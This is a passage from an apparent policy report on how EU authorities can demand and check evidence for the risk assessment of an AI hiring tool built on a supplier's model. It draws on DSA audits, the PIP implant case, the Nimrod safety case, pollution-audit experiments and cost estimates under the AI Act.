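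X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the next round. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a critical one. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the related concern that a firm may hesitate to criticise a platform's algorithms if it also earns fees from auditing the platform's accounts. Some auditors are less cautious. In 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

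Summary figures for these audits can make the results look better or worse than they are. KPMG (2026), one of the auditing firms, reports that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Yet KPMG also counts 19 platforms that received a negative overall opinion in the second round, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. Readers can learn little from either figure about the quality of a particular risk assessment.

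The samples that auditors test may also be too small. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), auditors barely described how they had chosen their samples, and one tested only 16 notices. If a platform handled 17% of notices wrongly, a random sample of 16 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) adds that outsiders can examine only auditors' written accounts of their procedures and cannot verify that the auditors followed them.

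### Eight announced visits

Notified bodies for medical devices have more power than DSA auditors, because manufacturers need their certificate to sell many types of device. They can still miss serious problems if they check only the manufacturer's file. The French company PIP, for example, sold breast implants it had filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, even though the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed its quality system.

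According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. A woman who had received the implants argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court held that notified bodies had to take such steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. EU law has since required unannounced inspections of device manufacturers at least once every five years.

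This case was deliberate fraud at one company, so it does not show how often notified bodies miss faults. But it supports two of the checks suggested for the hiring tool: comparing the firm's test log with its supplier's invoices, and testing the product without warning.

### What carries over to AI built on another company's model

Temu does not make the chargers sold on its site, just as the hiring firm does not make its model. The Commission still expected Temu to base its assessment on specific evidence about its own service. By the same reasoning, the hiring firm would need results from its own tool to defend its risk assessment, and could not just copy general statements about language models from its supplier's documentation. It should also read its supplier's test reports before accepting them, which Temu often did not do with its sellers' reports.

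The three laws differ in ways that affect how easily anyone could discover a bad assessment:

| | New York's law | DSA | AI Act, for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the strict duties apply? | The employer, without telling anyone | The Commission | The provider, which must register even if it claims an exemption |
| Must an outsider audit the product? | Yes, every year | Yes, every year | No |
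| What can the public read? | A summary of the bias audit | Versions of the assessment and the audit | A database entry, but not the risk assessment |
| Who usually made the algorithm? | A vendor | The platform | The firm, using a supplier's model |

Registration gives European officials a list of products to check, which officials in New York lack, although a provider that never registers can still escape notice. In other respects the hiring tool is harder to supervise. Researchers and journalists cannot read its risk assessment, so fewer people can alert the authority to a weak one. The Commission supervises a few dozen very large platforms, while national authorities may have to supervise thousands of small providers.

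Testing a model is also harder than testing a charger. A single overheating charger is evidence of a fault, but the official needs hundreds of paired CVs or several thousand real applicants to show that a model discriminates. She can keep the charger and test it again next year, whereas the supplier may have replaced the model by then. The hiring firm also has to pass many questions about its model on to another company, while TikTok can answer questions about its own recommendation system.

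### Staff and testing facilities

In April 2026 the Commission's public list of contact points named bodies in only eight countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The choices in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited a final national decision. Other countries may also have acted, since the Commission was still considering notifications it had received, but people there had no listed contact for complaints.

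The bodies have different backgrounds. Spain chose a specialised AI agency, Italy its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection authority and Luxembourg its data protection authority. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators, and Ireland a government ministry. A consumer authority may know how to buy and test products secretly, and a data protection authority is more used to examining how companies handle personal data, but neither necessarily has staff who can design a bias test.

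The AI Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, fundamental rights and product safety. Member states must report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, starting in August 2025. No comparable figures for technical staff appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many specialists a given country has.

Checking how the hiring tool reads 3,000 CVs takes roughly 250 hours. An authority that did this for 20 products a year would need about 5,000 hours, or about three people working full-time. Testing the products for bias and reading their risk assessments would take additional time.

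Shared facilities could reduce this burden. Article 84 of the Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test products for authorities, develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. The Commission does not appear to have announced any by early December 2026. The EU already co-funds testing facilities for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, but these mainly help companies try out their own products. A shared laboratory would be especially useful for general-purpose models, because it could test one version of a model with CVs in several languages and give the results to every authority that supervises a product built on that version.

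### Effects on companies that nobody inspects

A duty can change what companies do even if supervisors seldom check compliance. Some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools although the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. These cases show that the law had an effect, but hiring did not necessarily become fairer, because recruiters who read CVs without a tool can also discriminate.

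Clear guidance can also improve what companies write. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect children. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their procedures with these guidelines in their 2026 reports, which they had not done a year earlier. Snapchat added to its assessment the risks that children under 13 would use its service and that criminals would recruit children there. The reports do not show whether children are safer.

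The best evidence on actual conduct comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

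The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show the effect of the repeated measurements alone. Such measurements would also cost more for a hiring tool than for a chimney, because an inspector can measure smoke in one visit but needs thousands of CVs to measure the tool's errors.

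## What evidence can a regulator reasonably require?

Fresh test CVs, repeated measurements and client records all cost money, and some of the information an official wants belongs to a company she is not investigating. What she can reasonably demand from the hiring firm depends on the law, how much harm the tool could do, and whether the missing information would change her conclusion.

### Legal limits on what an authority can ask for

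EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, so a demand for evidence must help the authority reach a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to that aim. Article 78 of the AI Act applies this principle to data. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary" to assess a system's risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. For example, an official who doubts the error rate a firm reports can ask for the test records behind it, but would struggle to justify asking for all the engineers' emails from that year.

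Article 78 also requires authorities to protect trade secrets. This limits what the official may do with the firm's prompts once she has them, but it does not give the firm a general right to withhold them.

Another limit is the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. The EU Court of Justice considered it in 2018 in *Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori*. The European Commission had found that an Italian property tax exemption for bodies such as church schools was illegal state aid, but it did not order Italy to recover the money because Italian registers could not show which buildings had housed commercial activities. The Court annulled the decision not to order recovery because the Commission had not examined whether Italy could get the information another way.

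The hiring firm cannot hand over training records that only its supplier holds, but it should be able to show that it asked for the information and looked for other evidence. It must still demonstrate that its tool complies with the Act when an authority makes a reasoned request. An official should therefore not fine the firm for lacking a document it could not obtain, but may restrict sales of the tool if the remaining evidence does not support the firm's conclusion.

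Schnurr proposes a matching minimum for suppliers, who should provide all compliance-relevant information that the system provider cannot reasonably obtain itself. Under this rule, the supplier would have to disclose when it plans to change the model, because testing cannot reveal that. The firm would have to measure how often its tool misreads foreign diplomas, since it can do so with test CVs.

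### What an official may conclude from silence

Equality law already has rules for decisions that nobody outside a company can explain. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, employees of a Danish manufacturer could not tell how it had calculated their individual pay supplements. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, and the pay system completely lacked transparency, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose any information among the facts that pointed to discrimination.

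Both cases were lawsuits against employers, so they do not bind an official who is checking a product, but their reasoning still suits her task. If she finds that the tool shortlists far fewer women than equally qualified men, the firm should have to explain the difference, and saying that it cannot see inside the model is not an explanation.

A regulator should draw a weaker conclusion about a firm when the supplier, rather than the firm itself, refuses to answer. The firm does not know what the supplier is withholding, so the regulator can infer little about the firm's honesty from the refusal. But the firm's evidence is still incomplete, and the regulator should not assume that the missing information is favourable.

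The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets a similar limit. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The directive covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It could help a patient injured by a medical app, but not an applicant who lost an interview, because it does not cover that kind of harm.

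### Four responses to a missing fact

Many missing facts would not change the result of a risk assessment, and the official can identify them by repeating the firm's calculation with the worst plausible value for each. According to the firm's risk register, the tool misread 0.5% of standard CVs and 0.7% of unusual ones, and the firm had set the limit for unusual CVs at 1.5 times the standard rate, or 0.75%. If the model had seen some of the test CVs in training and the true rate for unusual CVs was 0.8%, the tool would fail. Whether the training data included the test CVs therefore matters, at least until the firm repeats the test with new ones. The number of parameters in the model does not matter, because no plausible number would change the result.

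If a fact matters and no further test can replace it, the firm or the official has four options.

**A narrower use.** The firm could sell the tool only for the kinds of CV on which it has good evidence, and have recruiters read the rest. This needs no help from the supplier and keeps most of the tool's benefit, since 80% of the CVs at the example client are standard. But that client's recruiters would read 2,000 unusual CVs a year, which would take about 167 hours at five minutes each. If they hurry, the nurses with foreign diplomas may be no better off.

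A good safeguard works whatever caused the error, even if the supplier has not discovered the cause, and may keep working after the model changes. For example, applicants who check the facts a tool has extracted can correct a misread diploma without anyone knowing why the model misread it. This check does not let them correct a ranking that undervalues a diploma the tool read correctly. The firm also has to test each safeguard before relying on it.

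**Evidence from the supplier.** Only the supplier can explain some errors, and one answer can serve all its customers. If 1,000 firms each spent 250 hours testing how the same model reads foreign qualifications, they would spend 250,000 hours in total. The supplier could spend 5,000 hours on a much better test and still use only a fiftieth of that time. Each firm would still have to test its own product, but it could start from the weaknesses the supplier had found. However, suppliers may stop serving high-risk customers if they consider the duties uncertain or excessive. Schnurr warns that this would be especially harmful in fields such as medical treatment, where AI could do a great deal of good.

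A regulator could bar the firm from selling the tool until it can estimate the risk. Applicants did not choose the tool and gain little from it, so they should not have to bear a risk that the firm cannot estimate. Employers can hire without the tool, as they did before such tools existed, while the firm looks for evidence. But recruiters also misread CVs and discriminate, so a ban would not eliminate the risk. If officials banned every product whose model had unknown features, they would ban almost all of them, including some that treat applicants more fairly than people do.

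A ban is most reasonable when the missing fact could conceal serious harm and neither a narrower use nor a tested safeguard would contain that harm. An app that lets a language model alone decide insulin doses could justify a ban. For the hiring tool, the official could order the firm to send unusual CVs to recruiters for three months while it tests the tool on new ones and presses the supplier for answers. She should set an end date because otherwise neither company has much reason to hurry.

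### Setting out the argument in an assurance case

Even when the firm has enough evidence, an official may struggle to see how a thousand pages of test reports support the conclusion that the tool is acceptable. An assurance case explains how the evidence supports that conclusion. The best-known type is the safety case, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes as an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. British regulators made the method a legal requirement for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and engineers also use it for railways and military aircraft.

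An assurance case starts with a precise claim about a particular product and use. In the argument, the firm divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to support it. It backs each smaller claim with evidence, such as a test result. A good case also includes the doubts that could defeat it and what the firm has done about each one. The AI Act does not require this format, but the firm could build a case from material that its technical documentation must contain anyway.

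A firm that wants to show that its tool does not disadvantage women might claim that their chances of an interview are no more than two percentage points below those of equally qualified men. Even this strict-sounding limit would not have exposed the fault with career gaps. Suppose that half of the 10,000 applicants at the client were women, as were 800 of the 1,000 applicants with career gaps. The tool shortlisted 2% of applicants with gaps and 5.3% of the others. Altogether it shortlisted 240 of 5,000 women (4.8%) and 260 of 5,000 men (5.2%). The difference is only 0.4 points, although women with career gaps had less than half the chance of applicants without them.

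The claim therefore has to cover the women most at risk, and the threshold has to suit the length of the shortlist. A better version would be: "When the tool shortlists the top fifth of applicants for nursing jobs, the shortlisting rate for women, and separately for women with career breaks, is at most two percentage points below that of equally qualified men without breaks." The tests must rule out a gap larger than this threshold. Equality law still forbids the firm from deliberately treating women worse, even if the gap stays within it.

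The firm tests this with 2,000 CVs, each in several versions. In one set of pairs, only the name differs. In the other, a man with ten years of continuous experience competes with a woman who also has ten years of experience but took a three-year break. The table gives invented results.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What the firm does not know about the model | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|---|
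| A woman's name does not lower her chances | Only the man shortlisted in 40 pairs, only the woman in 30 | Whether it saw these CVs in training | CVs that have never been online |
| A woman's career break does not lower her chances | Only the man shortlisted in 56 pairs, only the woman in 40 | Which other clues to a person's sex affect its scores | Tests of other clues, such as part-time work; hiding irrelevant details from the model |
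| The tests resemble real use | Job advertisements and company texts from ten clients | How strongly the surrounding text affects its scores | Separate results for each client; later comparison with real shortlists |
| The results still apply | The model's version name and regular checks for changes | Whether and when the supplier will change it | A notice period in the contract; a new test before each switch |

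The difference is 0.5 points in the first set of pairs and could be as large as 1.3. In the second set it is 0.8 points and could be as large as 1.8. Both upper limits are below two points, so the tests support the claim.

The second set leaves little room for error. For example, if the supplier revealed that its model favours applicants who describe themselves as "available full-time", the firm would have to test that phrase before it could keep the claim. An official who reads the case can see at once which conclusion such a discovery would affect. She can also see that the case covers only women who apply for nursing jobs, so the firm needs further evidence for other occupations and for disabled or older applicants.

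With this format, the firm would also have had to write down why its original name test was enough to rule out sex discrimination, which would have made the weak step easy to spot.

### When the assurance case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed the safety case, with advice from the defence company QinetiQ and oversight by a team at the Ministry of Defence.

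Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, but recommended calling the documents "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors.

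Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic objection that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She argues that analysts should instead look for ways the system could cause harm. The hiring firm has an added incentive to find reassuring evidence because it cannot sell the tool without it.

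There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases make products safer. Companies usually introduce them together with new rules and inspections, so the effects are hard to separate. Research on software reviews may help show how to review an assurance case. In a 1995 experiment, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili asked 48 graduate students to find faults in descriptions of what a program should do. Students who each looked for a specific kind of fault, following detailed instructions, found more than those who used a general checklist. Students with the checklist did no better than those given no method. Some later repetitions did not find the same advantage for detailed instructions, and a student exercise differs greatly from an official's investigation. Still, the experiment suggests that "How could a career break lower this score?" is a more useful instruction than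 "Check for bias".

Williams and colleagues point out that if many more companies had to produce safety cases, there might not be enough qualified people to write them, and regulators might have less time to examine each one. This is a good reason not to require a long assurance case for every high-risk system. A small firm could instead write two pages on its most serious risk and ask someone who did not build the tool to spend a day looking for flaws in the argument. The regulator should be suspicious if the firm still lists no doubts after that review.

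### A minimum set of evidence

Most investigations can start without a full assurance case. The table suggests what evidence the official could request from any provider of a hiring tool, and when she would have grounds to request more.

| Task | Minimum evidence | Who holds it | How a supervisor can check it | When more is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Intended use and likely misuse; a list of hazards, including weaknesses of the model; questions to the supplier and its replies | The firm; the supplier for weaknesses it has found | Compare the list with complaints, research and other firms' registers; try some unusual CVs | The tool enters a new country or occupation, or the supplier reports a new weakness |
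| Estimating risks | Thresholds set before testing; the test plan and all results; rates for the groups most at risk, with upper limits | The firm; clients for interview records | Rerun some tests; use fresh CVs; compare the test log with the supplier's invoices | The result is close to the threshold, the test CVs may have leaked, or the possible harm is severe or widespread |
| Reducing risks | Results before and after each measure; reasons for rejecting stronger measures; the decision to accept the remaining risk | The firm; clients for what recruiters do | Test the product with the measure in place; give recruiters lists with planted errors | The measure depends on people noticing mistakes, or nothing limits the model's influence on the result |
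| Monitoring | A plan; errors and complaints for each model version; test results for each update | The firm, its clients and the supplier | Compare the figures with incident reports and client records; ask which updates the firm rejected | Complaints rise, a gap between groups appears, or the model changes without notice |

The minimum evidence does not include the model's parameters or training data, because the official could rarely use them and can check most of the firm's estimates without them. If a fault remains unexplained after these checks, she has a much better case for asking the AI Office for information about the model.

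Some of this evidence will exist only if the supplier volunteers it, because the firm cannot ask about a weakness it has never heard of. Schnurr therefore suggests that agreements combine information that suppliers send unprompted, such as notice of updates, with answers to customers' specific questions. Suppliers could publish general facts so that customers do not have to request them one by one. The official should accept a published document as evidence only if it names the version of the model it describes, since otherwise neither she nor the firm can tell whether it is out of date.

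### What the evidence costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

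The lower figures look optimistic for the hiring tool. At €50 an hour, the 250 hours needed to check 3,000 CVs would cost €12,500, about twice the Commission's estimate for all the requirements. If the firm spent €50,000 on evidence in its first year, apart from the quality management system, that would be 2.5% of a turnover of €2 million, a serious expense for a small company. With 500,000 applicants a year, however, it would be ten cents per applicant. A firm with a single client and 10,000 applicants would pay €5 per applicant for the same evidence. The number of people a product affects is therefore a better guide to how much evidence is proportionate than its maker's number of employees, although severe harm can justify an expensive test even when few people are affected.

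Companies describe a heavier burden than the Commission expected. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations in autumn 2025. Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklift trucks, objected less to registering its AI systems than to producing and updating "20 or 50" documents for them. The bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with German banking rules it already followed. The head of a health technology company said a start-up in a high-risk field had to hire both a chief technology officer and a regulatory officer on its first day.

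Civil society groups in the same study had almost the opposite complaint. They doubted that the documentation would help outsiders much, because the public will see so little of it. Both complaints can be true, since a company can spend a great deal on files that nobody reads. The study cannot show how common either experience is, because it relied on interviews with few organisations, held long before the duties for high-risk systems applied. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study.

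### Who should carry the burden?

The case for giving model suppliers more duties is that they hold information nobody else has. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. Hacker and colleagues propose that only small and medium-sized suppliers of open models should keep their exemption from the standard documentation. Large companies that release open models would then have to give system providers the same information as suppliers of closed models do. This change is sensible because a large company can afford the documentation, and a firm that uses the model for hiring needs it whether the model is open or closed.

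However, suppliers cannot provide all the evidence. Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the provider cannot give a customer all the necessary information without knowing what the customer will use the product for. A supplier can report how well its model reads diplomas in 20 languages, but it cannot judge the hiring firm's thresholds or how a particular employer uses the ranking.

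A company that trains a model further can weaken its safeguards or give it new abilities. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both model suppliers and the companies that modify their models, along with duties on suppliers to consider how others might modify them. They say governments should add duties for the companies that modify models only if those companies can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

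Those duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the company had either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risks. The company would then have to register and show that it had not raised the risk too far or had taken effective measures against it. Williams and colleagues choose this narrow approach because the companies that modify models are many and varied, and broad rules could burden start-ups and overwhelm regulators.

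Their conclusion does not support lighter duties for the hiring firm. They leave out companies that use a model unchanged for a specific purpose, which probably describes the firm as long as it only writes prompts. Many of their examples also concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the original model's abilities matter most, while much of the risk in hiring comes from the use itself. One of their ideas would still help a medical company that fine-tunes a model. The supplier could publish a safety case with clear limits, and the company would have to show that its version stayed within them instead of writing its own safety case from scratch.

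**Lighter duties for small firms.** Small companies have fewer specialists, and customers may choose a large competitor because it looks safer. In response, the July 2026 amendments in the Digital Omnibus on AI require a provider's quality management system to be proportionate to its size. They also let small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies meet some of the requirements in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the smallest companies. Every provider must still be rigorous enough for its system to comply.

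That is a reasonable compromise for procedures and forms, but it would make little sense for test results. A firm with five employees needs the same 3,000 error-free tests as a firm with 5,000 employees to support the same claim about its error rate. If the smaller firm cannot afford them, it can make a more modest claim and sell the tool for fewer uses, or share the cost of a common set of test CVs with other small firms.

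Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, told Hacker and colleagues that he opposed a general delay. He suggested that, if anything, authorities could avoid strict enforcement against small firms for the first two years. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, warned that a formal pause would prevent authorities from acting even against deliberate and very serious violations. The EU has since postponed the duties for everyone, which gives small firms more time but leaves applicants without the Act's protection for longer.

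Clear instructions could save small firms more money than weaker rules would. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark asked for guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules apply, which for hiring tools would mean by 2 June 2027. The Commission had planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A worked example of an acceptable bias test would be especially useful because a firm without a statistician could copy its design.

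The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued in a 2021 joint opinion that an outside body should generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on the market. An outside body has less reason to overlook a weak test than the hiring firm's director, who signs off a product that the company needs to sell. Assessment before sale can also catch faults before they harm anyone.

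The main obstacle is capacity. The head of the health technology company told Hacker and colleagues that the notified bodies for medical devices were already too few and overworked. If every hiring tool had to wait for a notified body, good products would be delayed along with bad ones, and a hurried assessor might check little more than the headings in a company's risk assessment. An assessment before sale would also cover only one version of the model.

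An arrangement in the amended Act could make a gradual start easier. If a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the Office is responsible for it and must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the assessor, but the Commission can withdraw the task from an assessor that performs badly. Lawmakers could try the same arrangement for hiring tools that rank more than, say, 100,000 applicants a year. The example firm, with 500,000, would then need an independent assessment, while a start-up with one client would not. Assessors could concentrate on the error and bias tests, and on the parts of the argument that rely solely on the supplier's statements.
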